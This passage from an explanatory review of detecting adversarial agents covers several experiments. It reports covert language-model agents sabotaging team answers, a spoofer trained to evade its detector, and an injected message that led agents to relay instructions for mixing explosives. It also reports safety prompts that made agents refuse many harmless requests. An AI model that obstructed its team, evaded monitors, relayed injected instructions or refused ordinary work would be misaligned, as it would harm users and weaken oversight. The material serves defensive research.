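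Ortner and colleagues prove that these tests do not significantly increase what cartels can enforce, and that in some settings the tests make collusion impossible. In one such setting, the best way to collude is to submit nearly equal bids, so a test for too many close bids can break up the cartel. A cartel may respond by keeping its bids apart, which Ortner and colleagues think may explain why very close bids were so rare in the Japanese auctions described earlier. However, a safe test can also be based on the shortage of close bids.

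Safe tests do not falsely flag competitive firms, at least with enough data. But they are also guaranteed to miss rationally adversarial agents, because these agents play a best response, as competitive firms do.

### Keeping the test secret

In their 2023 draft, Kawai and Nakabayashi suggest that regulators may want to withhold detailed information if firms can cheaply hide the evidence and carry on as before. Wang and Wellman's results support this, since their spoofer learned its disguises by training against the detector.

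A secret test may not stay secret, because adversaries can learn about it by seeing which agents it flags. Secrecy also makes it harder for innocent agents to defend themselves. In the pricing audit of Hartline and colleagues, for example, a seller can clear itself by trying a lower price, but only if it knows what the auditor measures.

Secrecy helps most when an attacker who knows the test can evade it and still keep almost all of the gain, as with the usual sandwich rule. It matters less if evading the test means giving up most of the gain. Ortner and colleagues assume that cartels know the test, and find that safe tests still do no harm and sometimes help. Their main results also hold if the date of the test is random. A regulator could therefore publish what it measures and keep the timing secret.

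### Removing or redirecting a flagged agent

The right response to a flag depends partly on how likely the flag is to be correct. In the example with 1,000 agents, removing every flagged agent would remove 9 adversaries and about 50 innocent agents. This is worthwhile only if an adversary does more than about 5.5 times as much harm as an innocent agent does good. If the observer removed only agents that failed two independent tests, this threshold would fall to about 0.3 times.

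Xie and colleagues compared two ways of responding to a flagged agent in their teams of language-model agents. One removed the agent. The other kept it in the team but sent it messages, written as if from the client, that reminded it of its role and the task. They tested both responses only on covert agents that argued for workable but worse solutions.

The covert agents lowered accuracy on general-knowledge questions by 12 to 14 percentage points, depending on how the team was organised. Removing them recovered about 10 points in several of the knowledge and arithmetic tests, while redirecting them usually recovered less. On programming problems, the covert agents lowered accuracy by 4 to 10 points. Removing them lowered it further in all three kinds of team, while redirecting them raised it by 2 to 4 points. Xie and colleagues suggest that programming benefits from having more agents, so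 even a flagged agent may be worth keeping.

Redirection also does little harm to an innocent agent, but it may work poorly on an agent with a goal of its own. The covert agents in these tests were obstructive only because they had been instructed to be, and new instructions could compete with the old ones. Kawai and Nakabayashi's letters were also a kind of redirection, and the firms that received them seem to have concealed their collusion instead of ending it.

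Removal can also fail if the agent can return under a new name. An intermediate response is to limit the damage while the investigation continues. One example is Copthall's deposit in the Indian case, which the regulator could return if it cleared the firm.

### How security measures can weaken cooperation

An operator can make every agent more suspicious instead of acting on individual flags. In *Multi-Agent Security Tax*, Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues (2025) measured the downsides of doing this. They simulated a chemistry laboratory run by seven language-model agents. An attacker sent one agent a message designed to make the laboratory mix explosive chemicals, and the agents often passed such instructions on to one another.

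Peigné and colleagues tried two kinds of defence, each in a passive and an active version. Safety instructions told every agent to beware of suspicious messages, while "vaccines" gave every agent a false memory of having handled a different malicious request safely. The passive versions only required agents to refuse malicious requests, and the active versions also required them to stop the requests from spreading. In a separate experiment, the researchers sent agents harmless but unusual requests to see whether the agents would still cooperate. The table gives averages for five OpenAI models released in 2024.

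| Defence | Runs without an explosion | Harmless requests accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 87.1% |
| Passive instructions | 87.2% | 52.3% |
| Active instructions | 87.8% | 60.7% |
| Passive vaccines | 83.3% | 87.5% |
| Active vaccines | 90.0% | 87.6% |

An agent raises a false alarm when it refuses a harmless request. Passive instructions increased the rate of these refusals from 13 to 48 per cent. The effect was largest in the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Active instructions prevented every explosion in that model, which would be a perfect score if only explosions were counted, but they also reduced its acceptance of harmless requests from 92 to 17 per cent.

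*A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) uses the general term "multi-agent security tax" for this trade-off. The vaccines improved security with no measurable loss of cooperation, so the tax is not inevitable. However, Peigné and colleagues tested only one laboratory and simple attacks, and accepting odd requests is only a rough measure of how well agents work together. A defence may also perform differently in other environments. *Architecture matters for multi agent security* reports that, in tests of how easily people could misuse multi-agent systems, the safest arrangement of agents in one environment was the riskiest in another.

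Suspicion could be especially costly among self-interested agents, because a profitable new deal may begin as an unusual request from a stranger. An agent that refuses half of such requests will be harder to exploit, but it will also lose business to less cautious competitors.
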